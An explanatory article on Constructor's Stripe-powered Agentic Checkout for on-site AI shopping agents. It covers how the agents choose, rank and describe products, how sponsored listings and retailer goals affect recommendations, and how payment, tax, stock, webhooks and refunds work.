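# Constructor's Agentic Checkout: paying through Stripe inside a retailer's AI shopping agent

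## What Constructor launched in October 2026

Agentic Checkout lets shoppers pay inside a conversation with an AI shopping agent on a retailer's own website or app. Constructor, an American company that sells product search and AI shopping agents to large retailers, launched it on 5 October 2026. Stripe, a payment company, processes the payments.

The feature works in two of Constructor's agents. The AI Shopping Agent takes broad requests, such as what to wear to a summer wedding or what to cook for the family. The Product Insights Agent appears on an item's page and answers questions about that item, such as whether a shoe runs small or what is in a face cream. *Constructor launches Stripe-powered agentic checkout* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that shoppers can ask questions, narrow down their options and pay without moving to a separate checkout. They can pay with Link, Stripe's consumer wallet,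 which stores payment details for use at many sellers, or with other methods that Bacudo does not list.

### The two companies

Eli Finkelshteyn and Dan McCormick founded Constructor in 2015, and Finkelshteyn is its chief executive. Beyond Agentic Checkout, the company makes the software behind the search box and product listings on large shopping sites. Constructor (2025) listed Sephora, Petco, The Very Group and home24 as customers, and said it tunes its results for revenue, profit and the share of shoppers who buy. The software uses the clickstream, the record of what shoppers search for, view, add to the cart and buy on a site.

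Constructor says it handles hundreds of billions of personalized "product discovery interactions" a year. *Constructor launches Commerce AEO for AI-driven retail sales* (Bacudo, 2026) repeats the figure without defining an interaction, which could be a purchase or a suggestion that appears while someone types. The figure is therefore better evidence that Constructor runs on busy sites than of how many people talk to its agents.

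Stripe is far larger. Businesses running on Stripe generated $1.9 trillion in total volume in 2025, up 34% from the year before, and the company counts more than 5 million businesses that use it directly or through other platforms. Stripe likes to compare this volume to world GDP, of which it would be about 1.6%, but the comparison gives only a sense of scale because payment volume counts the full price of every sale, while GDP counts only the value added. The $1.9 trillion was still the latest figure in August 2026, when *Stripe says "the singularity" has begun* (Primack and Lawler, 2026) reported on a letter from Stripe telling investors that its revenue had risen 41% in the first half of the year.

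Link, Stripe's wallet, is the part of Stripe that matters most for this launch. It has attracted over 200 million users since it began, according to EMARKETER's *Stripe appraises agentic commerce landscape in 2025 annual letter*. That total includes people who signed up once and never came back. Still, some of the shoppers who reach the end of a conversation with one of Constructor's agents will already have a card saved with Stripe, so they won't have to type a card number into a chat window on a phone, which is the sort of chore that makes people give up.

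Finkelshteyn said the partnership divided the work between Constructor, which had spent years helping shoppers find products, and Stripe, which had built a way to pay for them.

### Models, sellers and processors

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. A model that does this well enough can also answer questions and hold a conversation. A shopping agent is software built on a language model that helps a person choose products in conversation and may also help complete the purchase. A language model on its own doesn't have current stock information, such as whether a blue dress is available in a size 12 this afternoon, so the agent needs a connection to the retailer's product data.

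A card payment involves two separate businesses, a payment processor and a merchant of record. The processor, such as Stripe, handles card and wallet payments for a seller. The merchant of record is the legal seller and is responsible for tax, refunds and disputed charges. A shopper whose dress arrives with a torn seam would therefore go to the merchant of record for a refund.

Bacudo does not report who the merchant of record is in a sale through Agentic Checkout. It is very probably the retailer. Retailers turn the feature on with their own Stripe credentials, which suggests that the money goes to the retailer's Stripe account and that Constructor never becomes the seller. However, Constructor's contracts could add terms that aren't public.

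Retailers hope a feature like this will raise their conversion rate, which is the share of visitors who buy something or the share of visits that end in a purchase. If 1,000 people come to a site and 30 of them buy something, the rate is 3% per visitor. If those 1,000 people made 2,000 visits in total, the rate is 1.5% per visit. Vendors quote both kinds, so a conversion rate is hard to interpret unless it is labelled as per visitor or per visit.

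### Whose agent it is

Constructor's agents are on-site agents, meaning that a retailer runs them on its own website or app and shoppers use them after arriving there. The retailer decides what the agents can sell and can keep a record of what shoppers ask for.

Many retailers want this arrangement because they would otherwise leave the conversation with shoppers to another company. PYMNTS's *BigCommerce and Firmly Hand Every Merchant a Walmart-Style AI Agent* (2026) describes retailers adding shopping agents to their own websites to keep their customers and increase sales as chatbots become a destination for consumers.

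A third-party agent is a shopping agent run by someone other than the retailer, such as ChatGPT. Shoppers who use one may never see the retailer's site. Yang reports in *Stripe's AI Shopping Lead Puts Card Giants on Edge* that two assistants, Instinct and Meta's Muse, have begun to gain traction in shopping, and that Stripe has taken a leading position in how such agents pay. EMARKETER's *Stripe releases hundreds of features at Stripe Sessions* attributes the rollback of Instant Checkout, a feature for buying inside ChatGPT, to weak consumer interest.

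Some third-party agents are browser agents, which use a retailer's website on the shopper's behalf, going through the same pages and checkout as a person would. Sellers' platforms and payment companies have started to adapt those pages. Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, now lets a browser agent update the shopper's checkout and place the order once the buyer confirms it (Southern, 2026, *Shopify Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser Agents*). WebMCP lets a website offer its functions to an agent directly, so the agent does not have to find the right button. Stripe has also used WebMCP to speed up agents' purchases from the browser (Mecozzi and Kaliski, 2026, *How Stripe is designing Checkout for AI agents*). Stripe therefore has a stake in purchases through all of these agents, and the Constructor launch is one integration among several.

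A single purchase can involve more than one agent. Someone might ask ChatGPT for running shoes, follow a link to a sporting goods shop, ask the shop's on-site agent about arch support and then pay there. Commerce AEO, which Constructor launched in November 2026, tracks such visits from ChatGPT, Claude, Muse, Instinct and similar sources and shows the retailer which of them end in a sale.

### One purchase, before and after

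Constructor's stock example of a broad request is asking what to wear to a wedding in Aruba next month. Suppose a shopper types this on a retailer's site that has the AI Shopping Agent but not Agentic Checkout. The agent shows some light dresses. The shopper asks for something with sleeves, under $150, and the agent narrows the selection until the shopper sees a dress that looks right.

The conversation ends there, and the shopper completes the purchase through the usual checkout. Cross-Border Magazine's *Stripe says traditional checkout pages could disappear in the Agentic Commerce Era* lists the steps: the shopper adds the product to a cart, goes to the checkout, enters a delivery address, chooses a payment method and approves the order. On most sites these steps take several screens, and a shopper can leave at any of them. Bacudo reports that many existing shopping agents still find the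 product and then send the shopper back to this process.

Agentic Checkout lets shoppers choose a product and pay for it in the same conversation. If they already use Link, their card details are on file. Shoppers no longer go through a cart page and a separate checkout, and Constructor hopes fewer of them will abandon their purchases as a result.

The launch changes where the shopper completes the checkout steps, but the steps remain. An order for a dress still needs a size, an address and a delivery service, and somebody has to work out the tax. Bacudo's report does not cover how the agent collects an address or what the shopper sees just before paying. Those details will determine whether the new checkout is much shorter than the old one, since answering six questions in a row in a chat is little different from filling in a form.

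Stripe defines "agentic commerce" as online shopping in which AI agents find, compare and potentially purchase products on a user's behalf, as quoted in Cross-Border Magazine. The shopper might ask for a certain product under a certain price by a certain date and leave much of the work to the agent. Agentic Checkout, in Bacudo's account, does less. The agent helps the shopper choose and provides a place to pay, and the shopper completes the purchase. Bacudo doesn't mention an agent that buys on its own initiative.

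That modesty fits Stripe's own view of the technology. According to EMARKETER's summary of Stripe's annual letter, the company thinks AI can currently help shoppers in only two ways, by filling in web forms and by letting them describe what they want instead of searching by keyword. A Constructor agent with Link does roughly both, one after the other.

### What Constructor announced, and who uses it

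Constructor made the feature available worldwide at launch. That presumably means wherever Stripe will open an account for the retailer, since Stripe does not serve businesses in every country. A retailer that uses another payment processor can also turn the feature on without changing its payment arrangements elsewhere. Constructor plans to extend Agentic Checkout to more parts of retailers' websites and apps, though Bacudo does not say which parts or when.

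Constructor also says it was the first to build a checkout running on Stripe into an on-site agent. An earlier checkout from a rival using a different payment processor would not contradict that claim.

Nearly everything public about the launch comes from Constructor's press release. The Agile Brand Guide's *Constructor Launches Agentic Checkout, Powered by Stripe* (2026) is a repost of it, with a summary line that the feature "eliminates a key point of friction in AI-powered shopping." Bacudo's article and PYMNTS's *Constructor Teams With Stripe to Debut Agentic Checkout Tool* (2026) followed within five hours. Bacudo quotes only Finkelshteyn, not a retailer that has installed the feature or a shopper who has paid with it. A company is a good source for what it has put on sale and when, but a much weaker one for how well the product works. On that point, the three articles count as one source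 because they all draw on the same release.

Bacudo names Sephora, Under Armour, The Very Group, White Stuff, Target Australia and AMI Paris as retailers that work with Constructor, but does not say that any of them uses the Stripe checkout. A retailer can buy Constructor's search software without running either of its agents, and can run an agent without turning on the checkout. The announcement's only deployment figure is a 900% rise over the past year in the number of companies using Constructor's agents, which does not show how many use the newly launched checkout.

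As of early December 2026, no retailer is publicly known to use Agentic Checkout. When Constructor launched Commerce AEO on 23 November, seven weeks after the checkout, Bacudo listed the same six names as Constructor customers and did not mention Agentic Checkout.

There are innocent explanations. Large retailers often refuse to let suppliers use their names. Many also avoid changing anything near the checkout in the weeks before the November sales, so a feature launched in early October may have come too late to be added before then. Some retailer may also have switched it on without announcing it, though that would not stay secret for long, because any shopper using the agent on that retailer's site could pay there.

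## How Constructor's agents choose and describe products

Constructor has disclosed far more about its two agents than about the checkout inside them. Constructor's *What's new in our docs* lists the guide to the Product Insights Agent under August 2025 and the guide to the AI Shopping Agent under that November. Both guides came out about a year before Agentic Checkout, and neither covers payment. Constructor sells the checkout as an addition to the agents, so they presumably choose and describe products the same way when a retailer turns it on.

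### A camping trip in five phases

Constructor's *Learn about AI Shopping Agent* divides the agent's work into five phases. Its running example is a shopper who asks what gear to bring for camping in the Blue Ridge Mountains in March. Constructor doesn't mention the shopper's $150 budget until the fourth phase, but a real shopper would probably give it at the start, so suppose the question includes it.

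In the first phase, the shopper types a question into a chat window or picks a ready-made prompt, if the retailer offers any. The retailer designs the window and decides where to put it, often behind an icon in the bottom corner of the page. Constructor then receives the question or prompt.

In the second phase, the agent interprets the sentence and refines it with data from the retailer. It infers that the shopper is going to the mountains in late winter or early spring and may need a tent, a sleeping bag, a backpack and hiking boots. It searches the catalogue for categories such as camping and attributes such as cold-weather use. If the retailer has uploaded an article about camping in the cold, the agent can use that too. It then produces a narrower query, roughly "cold-weather camping gear under $150".

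The agent may never suggest a tent that would suit the shopper's trip if the tent's catalogue entry has a name, a price and a photo but nothing about the weather it can withstand. Constructor's *Implement AI Shopping Agent* tells retailers to fill in categories and attributes and update prices and stock levels before they start. Constructor also sells a tool, which it described in February 2025, that reads product text and images every day and adds missing attributes. That should work well for colour or sleeve length, but it is harder to tell from a photograph whether a tent will hold up under snow.

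In the third phase, Constructor sends the refined query to language models it has tuned to the retailer's line of business. These models add information the catalogue lacks, such as the difference between a three-season and a four-season tent, or how cold the Blue Ridge Mountains get in March. They also add requirements to the query, for instance that the tent should be waterproof. Constructor says that no personally identifiable information reaches these models. Names and addresses in a customer account are easy to withhold, but shoppers can also type personal details into the chat, and Constructor doesn't explain how it would remove a medical condition from a question about mattresses.

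In the fourth phase, Constructor compares the models' suggestions with the catalogue. If the models recommended a waterproof tent, it checks whether the retailer carries waterproof tents under $150 and has any in stock. When there are few, the agent may suggest related items, a slightly different request or a nearby price range. Constructor's personalization software then ranks the remaining products for the shopper. Someone who has bought camping gear from a certain brand may see that brand's tents first.

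This check is the best protection in the process, because it should stop the agent from recommending a tent that doesn't exist. It does much less to make the advice itself sound. If a model is wrong about how much it snows in the Blue Ridge Mountains, the catalogue has no snowfall data to correct it, and the shopper gets a tent chosen for the wrong weather. Constructor's example also applies the $150 to the tent alone. A shopper who meant $150 for everything could end up with a tent, a sleeping bag and boots that each pass the check but together cost $400.

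The check also depends on Constructor's copy of the catalogue being accurate. According to Constructor's *Releases*, products that have disappeared from a retailer's own systems can remain in Constructor's. In 2026 the company gave retailers a way to upload a list of the products they want to keep and delete all the others. By default, a safeguard stops a single run from removing more than half the catalogue. Constructor also added an export that retailers can use to look for out-of-date prices and availability. It probably built these tools because retailers had run into such problems, but it gives no figure for how often an agent recommends a product that has sold out.

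The fifth phase turns the ranked list into an answer, which can include text and sort the products into groups. Our camper might get a short explanation of why camping in March requires a warmer sleeping bag, then a row of tents and a row of bags. The shopper can then ask for something else, open an item's page or, with Agentic Checkout, pay without leaving the agent.

### How the conversation carries on

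Shoppers rarely say everything they want in their first question. After seeing the tents, the camper might ask for a lighter one, and the agent needs the earlier messages to interpret that request. Constructor uses a thread identifier, a code that links each new message to the earlier ones in the same conversation.

The retailer's site has to send the code back with every message. If it doesn't, Constructor assigns a new one and starts a new conversation. The agent then receives the request for a lighter tent without the earlier mentions of mountains, March and $150, and might well recommend a festival tent for $300. Constructor generates the code only if the agent's conversational setting is on, so a retailer can also run the agent without memory.

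When the code persists, the agent can remember a conversation after the shopper leaves it and comes back. In Constructor's demonstration, a shopper asks for help with an outfit for a summer wedding, looks at lightweight suits, then returns to ask for casual options with short sleeves, and the agent still has the earlier conversation. Constructor doesn't say whether the Product Insights Agent, which takes over on the item's page, receives any of that conversation. A shopper who told one agent about a wool allergy may therefore need to tell the other.

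### Ranking by clickstream

The personal ranking in the fourth phase, the part of the system Constructor is proudest of, draws on the clickstream. Constructor explains in detail how this ranking works for search results and category pages. The guide to the AI Shopping Agent refers readers to the same explanation, so the agent probably uses the same system or a similar one, though perhaps not every stage.

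Several times a day the system trains its models on what shoppers have done. When a request comes in, it retrieves the matching items and scores each one on four things:

- how popular the item is in general and how well it matches the request
- how well its category or group does for that request
- how often people who made the same request went on to click on the item or buy it
- what this shopper has looked at and bought before

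A search for "milk", for example, puts dairy milk above coconut milk because more people who type "milk" buy the dairy kind. A second model then reorders the top-scoring items using signals such as the shopper's device and location, the item's price and reviews, and how new it is. Finally, the system applies any rules the retailer's staff have set, which can move a brand up or down the page or fix an item in a certain position.

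Constructor calls the result an attractiveness score. It is mostly an estimate of how likely the shopper is to click on the item, add it to the cart or buy it. That usually overlaps with how well the item suits the shopper, but it isn't the same thing. Most tent shoppers want one for summer, so the tent with the best sales record is probably a summer tent. If the shopper needs a different kind, the earlier phases have to remove that tent before the ranking, where it could come first.

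A shopper's history can mislead too. Constructor's *How and when are results personalized?* says that clicking on a women's shirt doesn't mean someone plans to buy only women's shirts, and that the system looks for behaviour that predicts later choices. A person who buys one gift a year for a nephew will still be hard to predict.

### Questions about a single item

The Product Insights Agent's task is easier in one respect, because the shopper is already looking at a specific item. Constructor's *Learn about Product Insights Agent* sorts the questions the agent can handle into four types. Suitability questions are about whether the item suits a particular use or user, such as long-distance running or a child under three. Detail questions cover things like fabric, weight and battery life. Comparison questions set the item against an older model or another material. Suggestion questions are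 requests for a smaller version or something to go with the item.

Language models interpret a shopper's question and decide where to look for the answer. They can use the item's description and attributes, customer reviews, the retailer's guides and articles, or their own general knowledge. In Constructor's examples, the agent checks a catalogue field to say whether a lamp takes a dimmable bulb, combines the description with customer reviews to say whether an item runs true to size, and uses a buying guide to say whether a mattress suits side sleepers.

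The sample answers differ in whether they give a source. The answer about sizing mentions the item description and the customers who agreed with it. The answer about the mattress calls it "an excellent choice for side sleepers" without giving a source, although the claim comes from a guide that the retailer wrote and that Constructor classes among "marketing and content assets". A shopper reading the guide would know that the claim came from the retailer, but could take it for an independent finding in the agent's answer.

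Constructor then sends back the answer with three follow-up questions, and the retailer's site displays them. Suggestion questions involve an extra step, which Constructor described in November 2025. The agent passes the request to Constructor's recommendations software, which returns a list of similar or complementary items. A language model then filters and ranks that list before the shopper sees it.

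Constructor's *Implement Product Insights Agent* requires only a name, an identifier and a description for each item, though it recommends sending everything that appears on the item's page. With only the required fields, the lamp has no field for dimmable bulbs, so the agent would have to find the answer in the description or rely on what is generally true of lamps. The guide doesn't describe when the agent should tell shoppers that it doesn't have the answer. Constructor does show retailers which questions their product information fails to answer, so they may fill a gap that enough shoppers run into.

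Reviews cause a different problem when they contradict the specification. In Constructor's sizing example the description and the customers happily agree. Suppose instead that a jacket's description calls it waterproof and six reviewers got soaked. The most useful answer would report both, but Constructor publishes no rule for such cases, and an agent that follows the description alone would be repeating the claim the shopper wanted to check. Reviews can also end up attached to the wrong version of a product. The upload format has a field for the version a customer bought, but it is optional, so a complaint about the narrow fit of a shoe could turn up in an answer about the wide one. (A review can also contain text written to manipulate the agent, which is a matter of security.)

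The riskiest source is the model's general knowledge. Constructor also lets the agent consult sources outside the retailer's site, which can help with an obscure part but widens the range of things it might get wrong. The AI Shopping Agent checks the models' suggestions against the catalogue before it answers. Constructor describes no such check for the Product Insights Agent, and the catalogue wouldn't help with many questions anyway. For example, if a toy's data doesn't cover small parts, it can't be used to check an answer that the toy is safe for a two-year-old.

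### Whose goals the ranking serves

Constructor sells its AI Shopping Agent to retailers, and its product page describes the agent as "purpose-built to increase revenue for enterprise ecommerce". The retailer picks the ranking's goal, such as profit or conversion rate. Constructor tests its signals against that goal and keeps the ones that do best.

Some of these goals serve the shopper better than others. Optimising for conversion would tend to favour products people will buy, which are usually ones they like. If two tents are about equally likely to sell, optimising for profit would tend to favour the one with the larger margin. Retailers can add their own signals to the ranking, and Constructor's documentation gives margin as an example of a field they may want to keep hidden. A retailer could therefore favour high-margin products without the shopper knowing, though Constructor doesn't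 say how many do. Retailers can also restrict an agent's search to part of the catalogue beforehand, according to Constructor's developer reference.

The retailer's staff can see much of this on a screen that shoppers don't have. Constructor's *View item recall and ranking details in Interact* describes the screen, which breaks down an item's score on search and category pages and shows which factor contributed most.

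The Product Insights Agent first shows its suggested questions evenly across visits, then learns which ones people click and which are associated with purchases and revenue. Constructor says good questions should help disqualify a product as well as qualify it. But a question with a discouraging answer, such as whether a table scratches easily, will tend to be associated with fewer purchases. If the agent chooses questions by revenue, it may drop that one even though a careful buyer would want to ask it. The shopper could then be left with a flattering picture of the table even if every answer is accurate.

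### Sponsored listings

Constructor also helps retailers sell advertising on their own sites. A brand bids for one of its products to appear on a search or category page or among recommendations, and pays when a shopper clicks. According to Constructor's *Learn about Sponsored Listings*, the system weighs the bid along with how likely the shopper is to buy the product and what the retailer would lose by not showing an unsponsored item in its place. A sponsored product can appear only where it could have appeared without payment.

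Constructor illustrates this with a shopper called Lina, who is browsing new arrivals. The system has to fill the third position on the page with either a hand cream that nobody has paid to promote or one of three sponsored products. It chooses the hand cream, which has an expected value to the retailer of eight cents, over the best sponsored product, a set of moisturizers with an expected value of seven cents. Those seven cents include three cents of expected advertising revenue.

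The example is reassuring, but the moisturizers lost the position by only one cent. If the brand raised its bid enough to bring the expected advertising revenue from three cents to a little over four, they would take the position, even though Lina wanted them no more than before. The calculation protects the retailer from ads that lose it more in sales than they bring in, but it helps Lina only as far as her interests match the retailer's.

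Sponsored items are not publicly known to appear in either Constructor agent's answers. The documentation for sponsored listings covers search pages, category pages and recommendations but doesn't mention the agents. However, since October 2025 advertisers have been able to bid for places in Constructor's "alternative" and "complementary" recommendations, the two kinds that the Product Insights Agent requests when a shopper asks for something similar or something to go with an item. Constructor hasn't said whether the agent's requests exclude paid items. If they don't, a sponsored product could already appear in a conversation, and the retailer would be responsible for labelling it because it decides how answers look on the page.

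Other companies have been open about putting ads in their shopping assistants. Amazon Ads' *Alexa+ tests product discovery through conversational AI* (2025) announced that shoppers who ask Alexa+ for products would get both sponsored and ordinary suggestions, at first only on Amazon's Echo Show devices. Amazon Ads now offers sponsored ads in Alexa for Shopping as well. Walmart executives have said they would put ads in Sparky, its shopping agent, according to Digiday's *Walmart Connect takes a play out of the Amazon playbook*. Because two of the largest American retailers are pursuing such ads, Constructor's customers will probably ask for them too.

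### An adviser with something to sell

People may treat a shopping agent as an adviser even though it works for the shop, and possibly for the brands that pay the shop. On a page of forty tents, a sponsored one is labelled and shoppers can compare it with the other 39. An agent might recommend three tents and give a reason for each in friendly, fluent prose, which makes a paid recommendation much harder to discount. Constructor encourages this trust, promising retailers that its AI Shopping Agent will give people the experience of a "trusted advisor".

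Shoppers are already wary of conventional ads. *Retail Media Has a Context Problem* (Zollan, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 1,500 consumers by Constructor and Shopify, in which 47% said they were more sceptical of sponsored placements than of unsponsored ones, and only 6% said they liked them. Even so, 32% had clicked on a sponsored listing and bought the product. Zollan, who runs Constructor's advertising business, concludes that retailers should put relevance ahead of bids. This is good advice, but it also describes what Constructor sells.

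One reply to the worry is that bad advice costs the retailer money, since a shopper who buys the wrong tent may send it back and one who feels cheated may not shop there again. Constructor says its agents reduce returns by setting accurate expectations, and its ranking draws on clickstream data that includes returns. A retailer that cares about repeat customers can therefore train the system to avoid products that disappoint them.

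This works well against advice that leads to an unsuitable purchase. It does little to stop the agent from recommending a tent that costs $40 more than an equally good one, because the buyer will probably never find out and has no reason to return it. When few tents fit the budget, the fallback of suggesting a nearby price range could also lead the buyer to spend more than necessary. The suggestion helps if the extra money buys a tent that survives the trip, but otherwise it is just upselling.

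Shoppers also know whose site they are on and don't expect a shop to recommend its competitors. Human sales assistants have favourites too, sometimes because they earn a commission. These points are a fair answer to the complaint that a retailer's agent prefers the retailer's products. They are a weaker defence of hidden payments from brands, because shoppers can know that a shop wants to sell them a tent without knowing which tent a brand paid it to recommend.

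A retailer could measure how much its agent steers shoppers by giving half of them an agent that ranks products only by how well they fit the request, and the other half the usual commercial ranking. It could then compare what each group paid and returned, and how satisfied they were a month later. The results Constructor advertises for its software are mostly increases in revenue, which goes up both when shoppers find better products and when they buy more expensive ones.

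## From a chosen product to a paid order

According to Bacudo, a retailer that already runs one of Constructor's agents can turn on Agentic Checkout by updating Constructor's user interface library and adding Stripe credentials to its configuration. The library is ready-made code for the chat window, product pictures and buttons that shoppers see and click on.

Constructor has published little else about the setup. Its *UI libraries* listed the libraries for both agents in early November 2026, a month after the launch, but didn't mention Stripe or a checkout. The best guide to the rest is therefore Stripe's general method for putting a checkout inside a website. Constructor may arrange the steps differently, but it can't leave many of them out.

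### Keys and servers

Retailers that use the library can update it easily. But Constructor also lets retailers connect to the AI Shopping Agent directly and design their own chat window. Those retailers may not have the library, in which case they would presumably have to adopt it or build the payment step themselves.

A Stripe account's credentials include two kinds of key. The publishable key can be placed in a web page where anyone can read it, but the secret key has to stay on a server because it can create charges and refunds. In the Stripe integration built by Saleor, which makes software for online shops, the shop's pages load the publishable key and never use the secret key or handle raw card numbers.

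Constructor's library runs in the shopper's browser, so its settings should contain only the publishable key. A server still has to use a secret key. If that server belongs to the retailer, the retailer has a third setup task that Bacudo doesn't mention. If it belongs to Constructor, then Constructor holds a key to the retailer's Stripe account, and a careful retailer would want to limit what that key can do by using one of Stripe's restricted keys.

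Stripe also has an arrangement for software companies that serve many sellers, described in *Sell through agents as a SaaS platform*. Each seller has an account connected to the software company's, and the company can take a fee from every payment. Constructor could have used this arrangement, but it asks retailers for their own credentials, which suggests a simpler one. Whether Constructor earns anything from each sale isn't public.

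### Three ways to put Stripe in a chat window

Stripe tracks a purchase with a checkout session, a record of one shopper's attempt to pay. The session can hold the items, discount, shipping, tax and total. In Stripe's *Build a checkout page with embedded components*, the seller's server creates the session and sends the browser a code called a client secret, which lets the page display and complete that session. A session expires after 24 hours.

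The seller can then build the checkout from separate Stripe components, such as a box for card details. Stripe's *Elements with the Checkout Sessions API* covers the browser side of this approach. The seller can instead place one complete Stripe form in the page, as in Stripe's *Embed a checkout page in your site*. The separate components seem better suited to a conversation because they can appear one at a time between messages. A complete form in a chat window on a phone would look a lot like the checkout page it was supposed to replace.

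Stripe's third option is a managed checkout for agent purchases, built mainly for selling through outside chatbots. The retailer uploads a product file, and Stripe shares the products with agents and runs the checkout when an agent starts one. Constructor's agent could conceivably work this way. A speaker in Stripe's *Agentic commerce under the hood* lists website assistants among the places where companies are adding these abilities.

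However, the reported setup is a poor match for the managed checkout. Stripe requires sellers who use it to upload their products, set up tax codes and request a connection that the agent must accept. Bacudo mentions none of these steps. The design is more likely an ordinary checkout session displayed inside the chat.

### An order for one jacket

Suppose a shopper wants a $120 jacket in green, size medium, and has a code for 25% off. Standard delivery costs $8, and the sales tax at the shopper's address is 8%.

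The checkout first has to turn a request like "the green one in a medium" into a product code. This is fairly easy on a jacket's own page. Constructor's library for the Product Insights Agent accepts an item number and a variation number from the page, so the agent can start with the colour and size the shopper has selected. This is harder in the AI Shopping Agent, which may be showing four jackets at once. In May 2026, before the launch, a shopper who picked one of its suggestions went to the item's page, which would normally have a size menu. If the new checkout skips that page, the agent has to ask for the size. A mistake is hard to catch later, because the medium and the large usually cost the same and the payment will go through for either.

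Next, a server checks the price and the stock. It should look both up in the retailer's systems instead of taking them from the conversation, since a language model can misquote a price and Constructor's copy of the catalogue can be out of date. Stripe warns that the managed checkout fails if the price the shopper saw differs from the price Stripe would charge. A failed checkout is inconvenient, but less so than being charged $120 after the agent quoted $90.

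The discount brings the jacket down to $90. Retailers often keep the rules for discount codes, such as one use per customer, no sale items, or nothing from a certain brand, in their ordinary cart software. A checkout that bypasses the cart has to apply those rules some other way, or codes that work on the rest of the site will fail in the chat.

Then the shopper gives a delivery address. Shipping and tax both depend on it, so the agent can't show a final total any earlier. Shipping adds $8 and tax adds 8% of $90, or $7.20, which makes the total $105.20. Some American states also tax delivery charges. The tax there would be 8% of $98, or $7.84, and the total $105.84. A retailer can use Stripe's tax software or another company's to apply these rules, but somebody has to give each product the right tax category, because even a winter coat and a ski jacket can fall under different rules.

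The shopper sees the total and approves it. Whether the shopper types in the card details or has saved them in Link, they go straight from Stripe's part of the page to Stripe, so they don't need to pass through the retailer's server or the language model. Stripe asks the card's bank for $105.20, and the bank approves or declines the payment.

When a checkout session is complete, Stripe notifies the retailer's systems with a webhook, an automatic message from one server to another. Relying on the shopper's browser to send this message would be less reliable, because people may close the tab or lose their signal just after paying. Anyone who knows the address of the retailer's server could send it a fake message about a paid order, so Stripe signs its webhooks and tells sellers to verify the signature.

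When the retailer's server receives the webhook, it can fetch the remaining details from Stripe in a single request and create the order. Webhooks sometimes arrive late or more than once, so the server should check whether it already has an order for that session before creating one. Otherwise, the shopper could be sent two jackets after paying for one. If the webhooks stop for a while, the retailer can ask Stripe for a list of recent completed sessions and look for orders it missed.

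By the end, several systems hold parts of the order:

| Part of the order | Where it comes from | What Stripe's records can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Green jacket, medium | Retailer's catalogue, with a copy at Constructor | Product code, description and quantity |
| $120 price | Retailer's pricing system | Unit price |
| Number in stock | Retailer's stock system | Not part of the checkout session |
| $30 discount | Retailer's promotion rules | Total discount |
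| Delivery address | Shopper | Full address |
| $8 shipping | Retailer's delivery rates | Total shipping |
| $7.20 tax | Stripe's tax software or another company's | Amount, type and rate |
| Card | Shopper | Brand, expiry date and last four digits for the retailer to see |
| Packing and delivery | Retailer's order system or warehouse | Only what the retailer sends back |

This list doesn't include the conversation itself. A retailer that wants to look up what the agent said about the jacket would be wise to save the conversation's thread identifier with the order.

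### Getting the order to the warehouse

A retailer can easily buy a ready-made system for taking payment. Creating the order can take more work, because a large retailer's order system is usually built to receive orders from its own checkout, with a customer number, a delivery method and perhaps a gift message in certain fields.

Purchases through third-party agents pose the same problem, and companies that sell order systems have built connections for them. *Stripe Agentic Commerce* explains that Chord's system supplies delivery options and checks stock while Stripe runs the checkout, then receives the order once the payment goes through. commercetools' *Stripe Agentic Commerce Suite overview* describes importing orders into the retailer's system and sending later status updates back to Stripe.

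Constructor hasn't explained how its own checkout turns a chosen product into a paid order. Its library might add the jacket to the retailer's existing cart, with Stripe handling only the payment. The cart software would then handle most of the work of applying discount rules, offering delivery options and formatting the order. This design would be close to the two-step setup that Bacudo describes. Alternatively, the retailer might have to write code that receives Stripe's webhook and builds an order from it, which could take a team of developers weeks. A retailer considering the feature should ask which design it would get.

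The retailer also has to decide which emails the shopper gets, since Stripe can send a receipt and most retailers' order systems send their own confirmation. If both are sent, they may show different numbers, because Stripe offers its receipt number as an order number and the retailer's system will probably assign another. Customer service then has to be able to find the order by either number. The agent should also confirm the order in the chat, ideally after the order has been created and not just after the payment.

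### When the last jacket sells

Suppose only one medium green jacket is left, and someone else buys it through the ordinary checkout while the shopper is typing an address.

How likely this is depends on how fresh the stock figures are. Stripe says that sending stock and prices every 15 minutes is enough in most cases for its managed checkout. If the jacket sells out at 2:01 and the next update is at 2:15, an agent relying on those figures can keep offering it for 14 minutes. The delay matters much less for a jacket with 300 in stock than for limited-edition trainers, or for clothes at the end of a sale, when many sizes are down to one or two.

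A live check at the start of the checkout shortens the gap, but the jacket can still sell to someone else in the minute or two before the shopper pays. The retailer has three main ways to handle that risk.

The retailer can reserve the jacket when the checkout starts. This stops another buyer from taking it, but people often abandon checkouts, and each abandoned checkout keeps a jacket off sale until the reservation ends. A ten-minute reservation might be reasonable. Since a Stripe session can stay open for 24 hours, the retailer also has to close the session when it releases the jacket, or the shopper could return later and pay for a jacket that someone else has bought.

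The retailer can instead ask the bank to set aside the $105.20 without collecting it, check the stock again, and collect the money only if the jacket is still in stock. If it isn't, the retailer cancels and the shopper pays nothing, although the pending charge may stay on their bank statement for a few days.

It can also take the payment and refund it afterwards. This needs the least preparation but is the worst experience for the shopper, who sees a confirmation in the chat, gets an apology by email an hour later, and then waits several days for the refund.

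Setting the money aside and collecting it when the parcel leaves is probably the best choice for most retailers, and many already do this in their ordinary checkout. Stripe's managed checkout has another safeguard called a hook, a point where Stripe pauses to contact the retailer's server. The retailer can use a hook to supply a current price or approve the order before it goes through. Constructor hasn't said what its checkout does when an item runs out, but an on-site agent has the advantage of being able to show the shopper an alternative, such as the same jacket in blue.

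### Adding Stripe only for the agent

If a retailer already takes all its online payments through Stripe, sales made in the chat can go into the same Stripe account. The finance team then sees these orders in the reports it already reads. The retailer may want to label them so it can count them, but little else has to change.

A retailer that uses another payment processor and adds Stripe just for the agent will have two processors, which will affect the people who handle refunds and accounts. Constructor's promise that the retailer's other payment arrangements can stay the same is still believable, since the old processor can keep handling the ordinary checkout.

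Refunds normally have to go back through the processor that took the payment. If the shopper returns the jacket and the retailer keeps the $8 for delivery, Stripe has to send back $97.20. The retailer's returns software therefore needs a record that the order was paid through Stripe and permission to issue the refund there. Returns to a store may be harder, because the till might work only with the other processor. The shopper could then leave with a gift card or a promise that head office will arrange the refund.

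Stripe also pays the retailer separately, on its own schedule and after taking its fees, so the bank account receives one deposit from each processor. If Stripe's fee on the jacket were $3, the retailer would receive $102.20, but its accounts would still need to show a $90 jacket, $8 for delivery, $7.20 owed in tax and the $3 fee. The retailer has to match thousands of these orders to the deposits every month and watch a second system for disputed charges. Moving some sales to Stripe could also weaken a volume discount the retailer has negotiated with its main processor.

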